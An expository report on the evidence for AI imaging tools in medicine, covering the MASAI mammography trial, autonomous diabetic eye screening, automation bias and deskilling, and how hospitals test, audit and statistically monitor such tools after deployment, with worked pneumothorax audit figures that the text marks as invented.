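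In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine radiologists reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic. On average, they had performed significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another. This difference matters most when a study compares software directly with humans. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations on breast imaging, cites a systematic review in which software had a pooled AUC of 0.87 on mammograms, compared with 0.81 for radiologists in reader studies. When researchers compared the software with the original readings of consecutive screening patients, the software's advantage disappeared.

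Comparing the same readers with and without a tool is fairer, because laboratory conditions affect both sets of readings. The comparison can still exaggerate the gain if the tool helps most with hard cases and the investigators have added many of them. Adding cases with disease also raises the positive predictive value, which makes the tool's flags look more trustworthy. In ordinary breast screening, radiologists who see 19 false flags for every correct one may start to dismiss all of the tool's flags.

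The gains in reader studies are often small. *ESR Essentials* cites a mammography product that raised readers' sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%, with almost no change in reading time. Researchers need a prospective trial to find out whether a gain of that size persists in a busy screening centre.

### The MASAI trial

Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) is the largest completed randomised trial of a diagnostic imaging tool in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the investigators randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. After 19 exclusions, the AI-supported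 group had 53,043 women and the standard group had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the software sent mammograms with low or intermediate risk scores to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and provided detection marks to support the radiologists. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, which works out at 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2. This is a 45% reduction, close to the 44% the trial measured.

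| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. A missed cancer does visible harm in these cases, and the software removed a radiologist from most readings, so the investigators wanted to rule out a serious increase. They chose a non-inferiority design, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a fixed margin, here 20%.

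The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is below 1.20, so the trial narrowly established non-inferiority. Standard screening had 176 interval cancers per 100,000 women, and the result is compatible with anything from about 62 fewer to about 32 more under AI support.

The trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. However, ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12% in the years following". That 12% is the difference between about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. If the true reduction were 12%, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. The AI group also had fewer interval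 cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than two centimetres (38 against 48), but chance could easily explain differences of this size.

The higher sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but its meaning depends on how the trial defines sensitivity, which is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Based on the published rates, screening found about 80 more cancers in the AI group than in the other (roughly 340 against 260), but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening. Others might never have caused harm, and finding such cancers, which is called overdiagnosis, raises measured sensitivity while exposing women to needless treatment.

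Two facts count against overdiagnosis as the main explanation. The gain in sensitivity appeared for invasive cancers but not for cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are more often harmless. Most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the expert-panel paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* treats as a sign of genuine benefit. However, small invasive tumours can also grow too slowly to cause harm, and Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three published analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

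MASAI tested one product in one national programme, and it tested the software's marks and risk-based routing together. Its results do not show how much each contributed, and they do not apply to a hospital that uses the same software but still has two readers assess every scan.

### Other trials in breast screening, colonoscopy and stroke

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review from September 2026, discusses MASAI alongside two other prospective studies. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports results from two large programmes that did not randomise women.

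| Study | Design | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Randomised | AI routing and marks against two radiologists | 6.4 against 5.0 cancers per 1,000 |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | Paired: radiologists and AI assess every woman | One radiologist plus AI against two radiologists | 4% more cancers (interval 0% to 9%) |
| AI-STREAM, South Korea | Prospective cohort | One radiologist with AI against one without | 5.70 against 5.01 per 1,000 |
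| PRAIM, Germany | Observational | Readings with AI support against readings without | 6.7 against 5.7 per 1,000 |
| Danish programme | Before and after | AI-assisted double reading against earlier practice | 8.2 against 7.0 per 1,000 |

The results of all five studies go in the same direction, although the studies took place in different countries and used the software in different roles. The review combined MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM and got a detection ratio of 1.13 (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.55), but advises against using the figure because the studies were designed to answer different questions. The German and Danish results are weaker evidence than their size suggests because women whose mammograms were read with AI may have differed from the rest, and in Denmark other changes between the two periods could also have contributed.

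ScreenTrustCAD needed fewer participants because its paired design used each woman as her own comparison. Two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the software's result, and any examination that the software scored above a fixed level went to a consensus meeting. The investigators could then work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found. The design cannot show how radiologists behave when they can see the software's result. The same limit applies to the tests of Google's software on NHS mammograms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used a simulation to estimate that replacing the second reader would increase detection by 17.7%.

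Randomised trials have also tested colonoscopy software that marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, on the live video. In a trial of 685 patients, Repici and colleagues found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it, according to Sánchez. In a trial of 1,058 patients, Wang and colleagues reported 29.1% with the software and 20.3% without it. Much of the gain in the Repici trial came from adenomas of five millimetres or less, and neither trial followed patients to see whether fewer developed cancer.

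In one trial, four comprehensive stroke centres introduced software that detects blocked arteries on CT, along with a secure messaging system, at different times. Doctors started removing the clot about 11 minutes sooner. The trial covered 243 treated patients, too few to show whether they recovered better, and could not separate the effect of the software from that of the messaging system.

Sánchez found no failed randomised trial of an imaging tool, but selected studies by judgement and without a second reviewer, so such trials may exist. Sánchez also notes that investigators usually design trials large enough to detect a benefit but seldom large enough to detect harm. The interval-cancer result in MASAI is valuable partly because it is one of the few results that address harm directly.

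### Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease

An autonomous tool's result does not need a clinician's agreement, so its accuracy affects care more directly. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial that led the FDA to authorise IDx-DR. Ten primary-care clinics enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease. Existing clinic staff took the photographs for IDx-DR after about four hours of training. For the reference standard, certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional images and scans of the retina's thickness, which a specialist centre graded.

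The software detected 173 of 198 people with more than mild disease. Its sensitivity was 87.2% after statistical adjustment (target 85%), and its specificity was 90.7% (target 82.5%). The confidence interval for sensitivity extended down to 81.8%, so the true figure could be below the target. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to less experienced photographers, a more demanding reference standard and less selective recruitment.

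A trial's sensitivity figure also depends on how it counts missing results. Forty participants had no completed reference grading. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. Another 33 people got no result because their photographs were too poor, and ten of them had the disease. Counting those ten, the software flagged 83% of the 208 people known to have the disease. If clinics also refer everyone whose photographs fail, they catch 88% but make more unnecessary referrals.

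In the trial, 96.1% of people with a reference grading got a result, but nearly a quarter needed eye drops to widen their pupils and many needed repeat photographs. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the software on 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital. Staff used no eye drops and took no new photographs once the software had rejected a set. Only 63.4% of patients got a result. The software rejected the photographs of 26.1%, and staff could not get a complete set from the other 10.5%.

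Failure rates depended heavily on who took the photographs. One nurse failed to get images from 15.8% of patients and another from 3.3%. A medical student had 46.9% of image sets rejected on the first day and none on the fourth, but 18.8% after more than six months without practice. Small pupils also made imaging harder, and patients without a result were on average about 15 years older than those with one. A clinic could avoid some of these failures by using eye drops and retaking photographs, as the US trial did. The German figures show the failure rates when a clinic skips those steps to save time.

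When the software gave a result in Germany, it rated the disease as more severe than the examining ophthalmologist did in 41.0% of cases and less severe in 4.8%. Some of the higher ratings may have been correct. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists looking directly into the eye found between 33% and 73% of the disease recorded by the research standard. But the software also rated the disease as more severe than ophthalmologists who graded the same photographs did in 43.6% of cases, so a weak reference standard is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

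Other clinics have had similar trouble. At Temple University in Philadelphia, 42.5% of retinal photographs from nine primary-care sites were unusable, compared with 14.5% from two eye clinics, according to The Hospitalist. Some showed an eyelid or the curtains, although all the operators had been trained, which suggests that training once is not enough. *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, in Retinal Physician, reports that the rejection rate in a study in Thailand ranged from 8% to 39%.

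A low rejection rate is not necessarily better, because a confident result from an unreadable photograph can lead to a patient being sent home instead of being photographed again or referred. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a study at an Indian health centre, the software accepted 99.5% of images but recognised only 8% of those that human graders considered unreadable. It also found just 26.5% of cases of macular oedema, a swelling that threatens central vision.

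The best argument for autonomous screening is that many patients otherwise get no examination. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* describes a randomised trial in which one group of young people had a five-to-ten-minute examination with IDx-DR, without eye drops, and the other was referred to an eye specialist in the usual way. Everyone in the first group completed the examination, while only 22% of the second group had their eyes examined. A large difference was almost certain because the first group only had to stay for a few more minutes, but the tool is designed to offer that convenience.

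An examination helps only if patients with disease get treatment. Digital Diagnostics, the maker of IDx-DR, cites a study at Stanford in which 30.3% of patients referred after an AI examination attended the university's eye institute, compared with 11.5% after remote reading by specialists. About 70% of those referred after the AI examination did not attend, though some may have gone elsewhere.

### Automation bias

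The average effect reported in a trial can conceal harm in the cases where the tool is wrong. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
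|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after an incorrect suggestion. The experiment does not show how often this happens in practice. Real products make far fewer errors, no patient was at risk, and the experiment compared incorrect suggestions with correct ones, not with no suggestions.

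Readers can also miss cancers because the software did not mark them. In a smaller eye-tracking study, ten NHS readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. On cancers that the software had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. If a tool misses 10% of cancers, a drop of that size would reduce overall sensitivity by about three percentage points. Sensitivity for the other 90% would have to rise by nearly four points to offset this. A tool can therefore mislead readers badly in an experiment and still increase the number of cancers found in a trial.

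Training may not stop wrong AI advice from misleading doctors. In one trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received advice from a language model, and those whose advice contained planted errors reasoned less accurately. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether they would have done worse. In another experiment, wrong advice misled doctors about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI.

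### Loss of skill

Automation bias affects decisions made with a tool, but clinicians might also get worse at working without it, which researchers call deskilling. The main evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews in detail. The study examined four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced software for detecting adenomas. It included only colonoscopies performed without the software, in the three months before and after its introduction.

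The 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before the software was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors they had recorded.

The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall. The patients examined without software after its introduction may have had fewer adenomas, for example because doctors chose the software for higher-risk patients. The time of year or the workload may also have differed. Three months is too short to show whether the effect lasts, and endoscopists used to the software's marks might regain their old habits within weeks of losing them. A stronger study would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without the software for several months, then have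 all of them work without it.

Even so, the possibility that doctors lose skill deserves attention in a safety case. A hospital may plan to go back to working without the software if it crashes, but that plan depends on its doctors still being as good as they were when the hospital bought it.

### Which tools need a trial

Trials are slow compared with software development. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026, and by then a maker may have released several newer versions of its tool. A reader study is much quicker. If twenty radiologists each read 200 mammograms twice, at about two and a half minutes per reading, they need about 330 hours in total.

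Regulators have mostly accepted reader studies, the quicker option, for tools that assist a clinician. The FDA notes that a prospective trial may be impractical when a disease is rare, because it would need too many patients. *Regulatory considerations* names colonoscopy software as an exception for which makers have run prospective studies. Such studies make sense here because the software can analyze only the parts of the bowel that the doctor inspects, and a stored video cannot show whether the doctor would have moved the camera differently while using it.

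Sánchez argues that researchers should directly measure clinicians' performance with and without a tool, and treat it as a main outcome. Work for the UK National Screening Committee, which advises on screening programmes, found that most commercial products for diabetic eye disease lack prospective studies of their use, according to Retinal Physician. The article nevertheless argues that the evidence already supports using such software for the first reading in established programmes, with humans checking every positive result but only a sample of the negative ones. The software would then in effect be autonomous for most patients.

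A trial is most needed when a tool reduces the number of people who look at an image, because there are then fewer chances to catch a missed disease. A program that only adds marks for a radiologist who still reads every image is less able to do harm, so a well-run reader study may be enough. By this reasoning, Vara's software, which reports normal mammograms with no radiologist, should have its own trial. MASAI is not a substitute, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram in that trial. The closest evidence comes from ScreenTrustCAD, in which software alone would have found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 93% to 104%). But two radiologists also read all of those mammograms, so no woman's result depended on software alone.

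## How hospitals test and audit a tool before and during use

A hospital that buys a well-tested tool still has to check whether it works with its own scanners, patients and staff. The British and American colleges of radiology both published guidance on this in 2026. To illustrate the guidance, suppose a hospital that takes 40,000 chest X-rays a year wants software that flags pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse. Doctors can treat a large pneumothorax within minutes of seeing it, but small ones are easy to overlook.

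### From supplier questions to full use

The hospital starts by questioning the supplier. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, suggests asking which British data the supplier has used to test the tool since its release, whether it will retest after an update or a change of scanner, and whether it collects incident reports from all its customers and informs the others. The hospital should also get written confirmation of which patients the tool is validated for, because public documents often don't make clear whether they include children. Answers are most useful when they come with a document, such as a surveillance plan or hazard log, that the hospital can hold the supplier to.

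Local experts then carry out an acceptance test by running the tool on the hospital's own cases. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* recommends agreeing beforehand what counts as an acceptable result, but lets the hospital set the figures. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) suggests using a set of local cases with a higher proportion of disease than usual. The aim is to check that the software works as intended with local patients and equipment, not to remeasure its accuracy.

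Suppose the hospital picks 100 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 300 without, and decides that the tool must flag at least 85 of the 100. It flags 91, so the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 84% to 95%, which is too wide to tell a good tool from a very good one. But if images were reaching the software in the wrong format and it flagged only 55, the test would reveal the fault.

If staff find the 100 cases by searching old reports for the word "pneumothorax", they will get only cases that a radiologist noticed, so the test set will be too easy. For lung cancer, the Royal College suggests starting with patients known to have had the disease and going back to their earlier X-rays, some of which will show cancers that the radiologist missed.

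The hospital then runs the tool in shadow mode to measure how often the software fails, how long it takes and how many alerts staff will have to deal with. The run also supplies examples of good catches and bad mistakes for training. It is much less useful for measuring sensitivity when the disease is rare. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a shadow run of Google's mammography software on 9,266 cases at 12 sites. The run showed that the threshold needed resetting, but at six cancers per 1,000 women, each site would have seen only about five cancers.

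Testing a tool silently for longer helps. *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024) describes eight months in which a Birmingham screening service ran a mammography tool silently beside its two human readers. The readers recalled 416 women, of whom 78 had cancer.

After shadow mode, a few trained clinicians use the tool on real patients. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a framework for introducing AI in radiology, treats this limited trial as a separate step before full deployment, so the hospital can look at workflow and listen to staff. The Royal College's 2024 guide recommends that clinicians interpret the image before clicking to see the tool's result, which should reduce automation bias. It also suggests considering restricting the results to trained staff, though some image-viewing systems can't do this.

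Before full use, the hospital should decide what would make it switch the tool off. The 2024 guide says that if an immediate and significant safety concern arises, use should stop until the supplier has a fix. The hospital has to work out the practical details, including who can switch the tool off overnight and who tells the emergency department. Suspending the pneumothorax tool would be fairly easy because radiologists still read every X-ray, but it would be much harder to suspend software that had replaced a second reader, since the hospital would have to find another radiologist.

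### What the Royal College asks hospitals to monitor

The 2026 guidance sets out four steps for a tool in use, starting with an inventory. Since October 2024, British regulations have required one for software that helps to interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays and CT scans. It must list the company, the brand name, the current version, the year of first installation and the year the current version went into use. The college suggests adding tools for other kinds of image. The year alone is not precise enough to trace a fault, though. If the number of flags doubles in May, the hospital needs to know whether the new version was already in use.

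The second step is to decide what to monitor. The guidance groups this under people, process and product. The last column gives a possible check for the pneumothorax tool.

| Area | What the hospital wants to know | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| People | Do all users use the tool as intended? | How often doctors open the result, and how often they overrule it |
| Process | Does the tool process every relevant image and return results promptly? | X-rays taken compared with X-rays processed; minutes to result |
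| Product | Does the tool detect findings accurately? | An audit against a reference standard |

A hypothetical case in the guidance shows why the first two rows matter. A hospital uses software to move abnormal head CTs up the queue, but the software does not handle children's scans. A child with a bleed waits several hours. The radiographer noticed the abnormality during the scan but did not mention it, assuming the software would flag it. An audit of the software's accuracy in adults would not have detected this problem.

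The department's remedy is to move every child's head CT to the top of the list, whether or not it looks abnormal. For the head CT tool in the earlier safety case, this would take far less work than collecting scans from 140 children with bleeds, but some adults would wait slightly longer.

The third step is to collect data. The hospital should compare the tool's output with pathology results or the patient's final outcome where it can, and otherwise with follow-up scans or the radiologist's report. It should track how often the tool and the radiologists disagree, compare results between scanners, and watch for changes in its patient population. It should also look for patterns in the errors and for any rise in follow-up scans.

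The fourth step is to act. One named person should be responsible for monitoring and report regularly to the clinical director. In the college's example, disagreement over pneumothorax rises from 3% to 8% across two audits, so the hospital reviews the affected cases and monitors the tool more closely until it finds the cause. A fall in sensitivity may justify suspending the tool. The hospital should ask the supplier for an explanation, handle the problem through its DCB0160 risk process, and report any harm or near miss to the MHRA whether or not the supplier is involved.

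The guidance sets no audit frequency, sample size or threshold for suspension, because these should depend on clinical risk. This is reasonable for a document that covers tools ranging from bone-age software to stroke alerts, but it also means that one hospital might suspend a tool while another keeps using it after the same fall in performance.

### A pneumothorax audit with numbers

The guidance includes a protocol for auditing a pneumothorax tool, first in shadow mode and again in live use. The simple version covers only the X-rays the tool flagged. A reviewer checks each one, looks up whether the emergency doctors had already spotted the pneumothorax, and calculates the tool's positive predictive value (PPV). Any hospital can manage this, but it cannot measure sensitivity because it leaves out the cases the tool missed.

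In the fuller version, a language-processing program searches all the reports for pneumothorax, ignoring negated mentions such as "no pneumothorax". The hospital then matches the reports with the tool's results. Here are invented figures for three months in shadow mode.

| | Report: pneumothorax | Report: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool: flag | 170 | 130 | 300 |
| Tool: no flag | 30 | 9,670 | 9,700 |
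| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

An expert reviews the 160 X-rays on which the tool and the report disagree, and finds a pneumothorax in 20 of the 130 that only the tool flagged and in 25 of the 30 that only the radiologist reported. The hospital accepts the other 9,840 results as correct, including the 170 X-rays that both flagged. This gives 170 + 20 + 25 = 215 confirmed cases.

- Sensitivity = 190 / 215 = 88%
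- Specificity = 9,675 / 9,785 = 99%
- PPV = 190 / 300 = 63%
- NPV = 9,675 / 9,700 = 99.7%

The protocol adds a measure called the enhanced detection rate, which shows how much the tool could add to what radiologists already find:

enhanced detection rate = extra true cases found by the tool / all confirmed cases = 20 / 215 = 9%

Elsewhere the guidance describes the same rate as the proportion of missed cases that the tool could have flagged. By that definition, the rate here would be 20 out of 20, or 100%, as it would in any audit of this kind, because the audit finds only the radiologists' misses that the tool flagged. The formula is the better definition. Even so, 9% is the most the tool could add, since a radiologist may dismiss a correct flag.

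### Cases that everyone misses

The audit overestimates sensitivity because it counts an X-ray as healthy when the tool and the radiologist both miss a pneumothorax. These X-rays are among the 9,670 that nobody reviews. If there are 15 of them, the true total is 230 pneumothoraxes, the tool's sensitivity is 83% rather than 88%, and the radiologists' sensitivity is 85% rather than 91%. The Birmingham screening service had the same problem, because its staff reviewed the cases that either the software or the readers would have recalled, but not those that both had passed.

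There is a rough way to estimate the hidden cases. If the tool and the radiologists made their mistakes independently, the expected number missed by both would be

(found only by the tool × found only by the radiologist) / found by both = 20 × 25 / 170 ≈ 3

But small pneumothoraces are hard for everyone, so the mistakes are unlikely to be independent and the true number is probably higher.

Reviewing a random sample of the 9,670 is not much help either. If there were 15 missed cases, a sample of 500 would contain none of them nearly half the time. Finding none in the sample would not rule out more than 50 missed cases overall. A more efficient approach is to check patients whose cases are more likely to have been missed, such as those who had a chest CT or a chest drain within a few days of an X-ray that everyone had passed as clear.

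Agreement between the tool and radiologists becomes a weaker measure of accuracy once the tool goes live. Radiologists can then see its output, and some will change their readings to match it, so agreement can rise without any improvement in accuracy. The hospital should therefore keep its shadow-mode results, which are the cleanest comparison it will ever have between the tool and radiologists' independent readings.

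The guidance allows hospitals to use the raw disagreement rate, without expert review, to detect change over time, provided that they use the same method each time. This is sensible because a constant bias matters less when a hospital only wants to know whether something has changed. Hospitals need statistical tests to decide whether a change is more than chance.

### The American practice parameter, ARCH-AI and Assess-AI

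The American College of Radiology wrote its practice parameter with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, and the college's council approved it in 2026. The parameter is similar to the British guidance but covers who should make decisions in more detail. Under the parameter, each practice should have a governance group that includes at least one doctor who is qualified to use the tool. The person who proposes a new tool should not sit on the group, and a developer should not take part in discussions of its own product.

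The inventory is also more detailed. Besides the version and deployment date, it should contain the acceptance test results, staff training records, and the rules for which images go to the software, such as a rule to send only adults' images. A practice that kept such an inventory would have a good chance of noticing the gap in the case of the child with the bleed.

The parameter contains no numerical limits and states that it is not meant to establish a legal standard of care. The American College of Radiology (2026) said in its announcement that the parameter guides sites to "define stop rules", but the parameter itself says only that the governance group should oversee retiring tools when necessary.

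The college launched ARCH-AI, a recognition programme for imaging facilities, in 2024. According to *ARCH-AI + Assess-AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026), a facility earns a badge by attesting that it has a governance group, an inventory, security checks, acceptance testing and monitoring. The paper, two of whose three authors work for the college, describes the criteria as intentionally not prescriptive. A badge therefore shows that a facility says it has these processes, not that they work or that the tools are accurate.

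The college may be moving towards a stricter check. On 1 December 2026 it launched what it calls the world's first accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI (Imaging Technology News, *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program*, 2026). The programme will evaluate governance, deployment and monitoring, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*, 2026).

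Assess-AI is a registry that collects results from tools in use. By the 2026 meeting it covered 12 tasks, including detecting pneumothorax and bleeding in the head. The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs* list four kinds of data that sites send: details of the scan and scanner, the tool's result, patient demographics, and the text of the radiologist's report. Software at the hospital helps remove identifying details before the data is sent. A large language model then labels each report, for example by whether the radiologist reported a bleed. The college calls these labels "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked them.

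In return, the site learns its concordance rate, the share of cases in which the tool and the report agree. The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025) shows a chart that compares this rate with the national rate for the same tool and task, with a 95% confidence interval for the national rate. Sites can also compare themselves with similar facilities, and the figures update monthly. If disagreement rises, staff can open the individual cases inside the hospital's network to look for the cause.

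Concordance can be misleading when a disease is rare. In the invented audit, the tool's output matched the reports on 9,840 of 10,000 X-rays, or 98.4%. If the tool broke and stopped flagging anything, its output would still match the reports on the 9,800 X-rays with no reported pneumothorax, or 98.0%. A hospital should therefore look separately at cases with and without reported disease, and at the number of flags.

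The confidence interval describes the uncertainty in the national average, so it narrows as more sites join. The result for a hospital with unusual patients could easily fall outside it even if nothing is wrong.

The registry's main strength is the number of hospitals it can compare. If a scanner upgrade makes a tool perform worse at one hospital, staff there may take months to work out why, but the pattern is much easier to see across ten hospitals with the same scanner software.

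### When the scanner or the tool changes

The Royal College describes a breast screening site where a commercial tool's recall rate tripled after a routine software upgrade to the mammography machines, so that it flagged nearly half of all examinations. This account merges two separate findings, and the tool was not in clinical use at the time.

In the original study, researchers ran the software on 55,916 stored examinations from the Grampian region of Scotland. At the maker's preset threshold, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the service had recalled. Nobody had previously evaluated the tool on that model of machine. The maker then set a new threshold for the site, which revealed the effect of an upgrade to the machine's software. The tool's monthly recall rate was between 8% and 13% with the old machine software and between 24% and 39% with the new version.

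The upgrade almost certainly caused the jump. Four machines received it at different times, and each machine's rate rose when it was upgraded. The first human reader's recall rate hardly changed.

Separate thresholds for the old and new software brought the tool's recall rate down to 13.0%, still more than twice the first reader's 5.4%. However, the tool would then have found 277 of 303 cancers, down from 298 at the preset threshold. The maker also needed 35 extra cancer cases from after the upgrade to set the new threshold reliably, about a year's worth for a centre that screens 5,000 women a year. Noticing the problem is much easier than correcting it, because a monthly count of flags would have revealed it without any information about who had cancer.

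Such changes are common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected the settings of 498 British mammography machines. Each of the seven models was running between two and seven versions of its software. Some Siemens machines used 80% of the standard X-ray dose and others 150%. One centre had custom image processing. A supplier's assurance that its tool works with a given model of machine is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the software version and settings. This information came from data stored with each image, so a hospital could check for changes automatically.

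Updating the tool itself can be just as disruptive. In the Royal College's second case, a hospital noticed different results after an update to software that measures lung nodules on CT. When staff ran both versions on the same scans, the versions disagreed about the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the difference in size was large enough to change the follow-up. The college gives no source for this case and does not say how many scans were compared. The comparison also cannot show which version was right, because that would require a reference standard, such as measurements by several radiologists. Still, if the software is updated between a patient's two visits, a nodule may appear to have grown only because the two versions measure it differently.

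### How many hospitals do this

There is little evidence about what hospitals do in practice, especially for imaging tools. The best American figures come from a 2023 survey that Paige Nong and colleagues analysed in *Health Affairs* in 2025. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger health systems were more likely to run local tests. The survey relied on hospitals' own accounts. It also covered predictive models in general, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of readmission, so the rates for imaging tools could be quite different.

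Enrolment in the American programmes also suggests that writing a monitoring policy is quicker than setting up the flow of data. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, an undated article written after the Assess-AI registry launched in late 2024, reports that 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined ARCH-AI. Only four systems were fully live in Assess-AI, although dozens more were preparing to join. At least 18 of the 22 were therefore not yet fully live in the registry, which Coombs and colleagues now list among the criteria for recognition.

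In England, Angus Ramsay and colleagues studied a £21 million NHS programme to introduce chest imaging tools in 66 hospital trusts. By June 2025, about 18 months after the contracts should have been in place, 23 trusts were still not using the tools in clinical practice. Old computer systems and busy staff were among the reasons. The study covers buying and early deployment, so it does not show how well trusts monitor the tools they have. The earlier finding that most digital tools in the NHS lack a documented safety case suggests that monitoring may be poor.

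Staff time costs more than registry fees and is a bigger obstacle to auditing. The Assess-AI registry charges from $1,500 for the smallest practices to $12,500 for the largest, plus $500 to register. In the hypothetical audit, an expert who spent three minutes on each of the 160 disputed X-rays would need eight hours every three months. Auditing ten such tools would take 80 hours, not counting the time needed to match the data and investigate problems. The Royal College also notes that some NHS trusts lack the language-processing software that makes the fuller audit practical, and recommends smaller manual reviews for them.

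Soliman argues that community hospitals largely lack practical tools for checking AI after deployment because they have less money, fewer physicists and less standardised scanning than academic centres. Soliman offers no survey data, but the claim fits the American figures. Small hospitals also see too few cases to measure a tool's sensitivity precisely. A hospital a tenth the size of the one in the audit would have about 21 confirmed pneumothoraces in three months. If the tool found 19 of them, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 71% to 97%. Such a hospital would do better to pool its results with those of other hospitals that use the same tool.

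## Statistical methods for detecting a decline in performance

A hospital that audits a tool every month will get slightly different results even if neither the tool nor the patients have changed. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* distinguishes this ordinary scatter, called common-cause variation, from special-cause variation, which has a specific source such as a new scanner. Statistical monitoring helps the hospital decide whether a bad month has a special cause. It works best when each patient's true diagnosis is known soon, which often isn't the case in imaging.

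### How many cases an audit needs

The usual tool is a hypothesis test. The hospital assumes that nothing has changed and calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one it sees. If that probability is below a limit, usually 5%, the hospital treats the change as real. The limit is the risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real change of a stated size.

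In the Royal College of Radiologists' example, disagreement between a pneumothorax tool and radiologists rises from 3% to 8% across two audits. The number of cases *n* that each audit needs is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm risk and 0.84 to 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.03 and *p*₂ = 0.08, this gives 7.84 × 0.1027 / 0.0025 = 322, and a slightly more exact formula gives 325. The table applies the exact formula to the hospital from the earlier audit, which takes 40,000 chest X-rays a year and confirms about 215 pneumothoraxes every three months.

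| Change to detect | Cases needed in each period | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rises from 3% to 8% | 325 X-rays | 3 days |
| Disagreement rises from 3% to 4% | 5,300 X-rays | 7 weeks |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% | 200 pneumothoraxes | Nearly 3 months |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 85% | 690 pneumothoraxes | Nearly 10 months |

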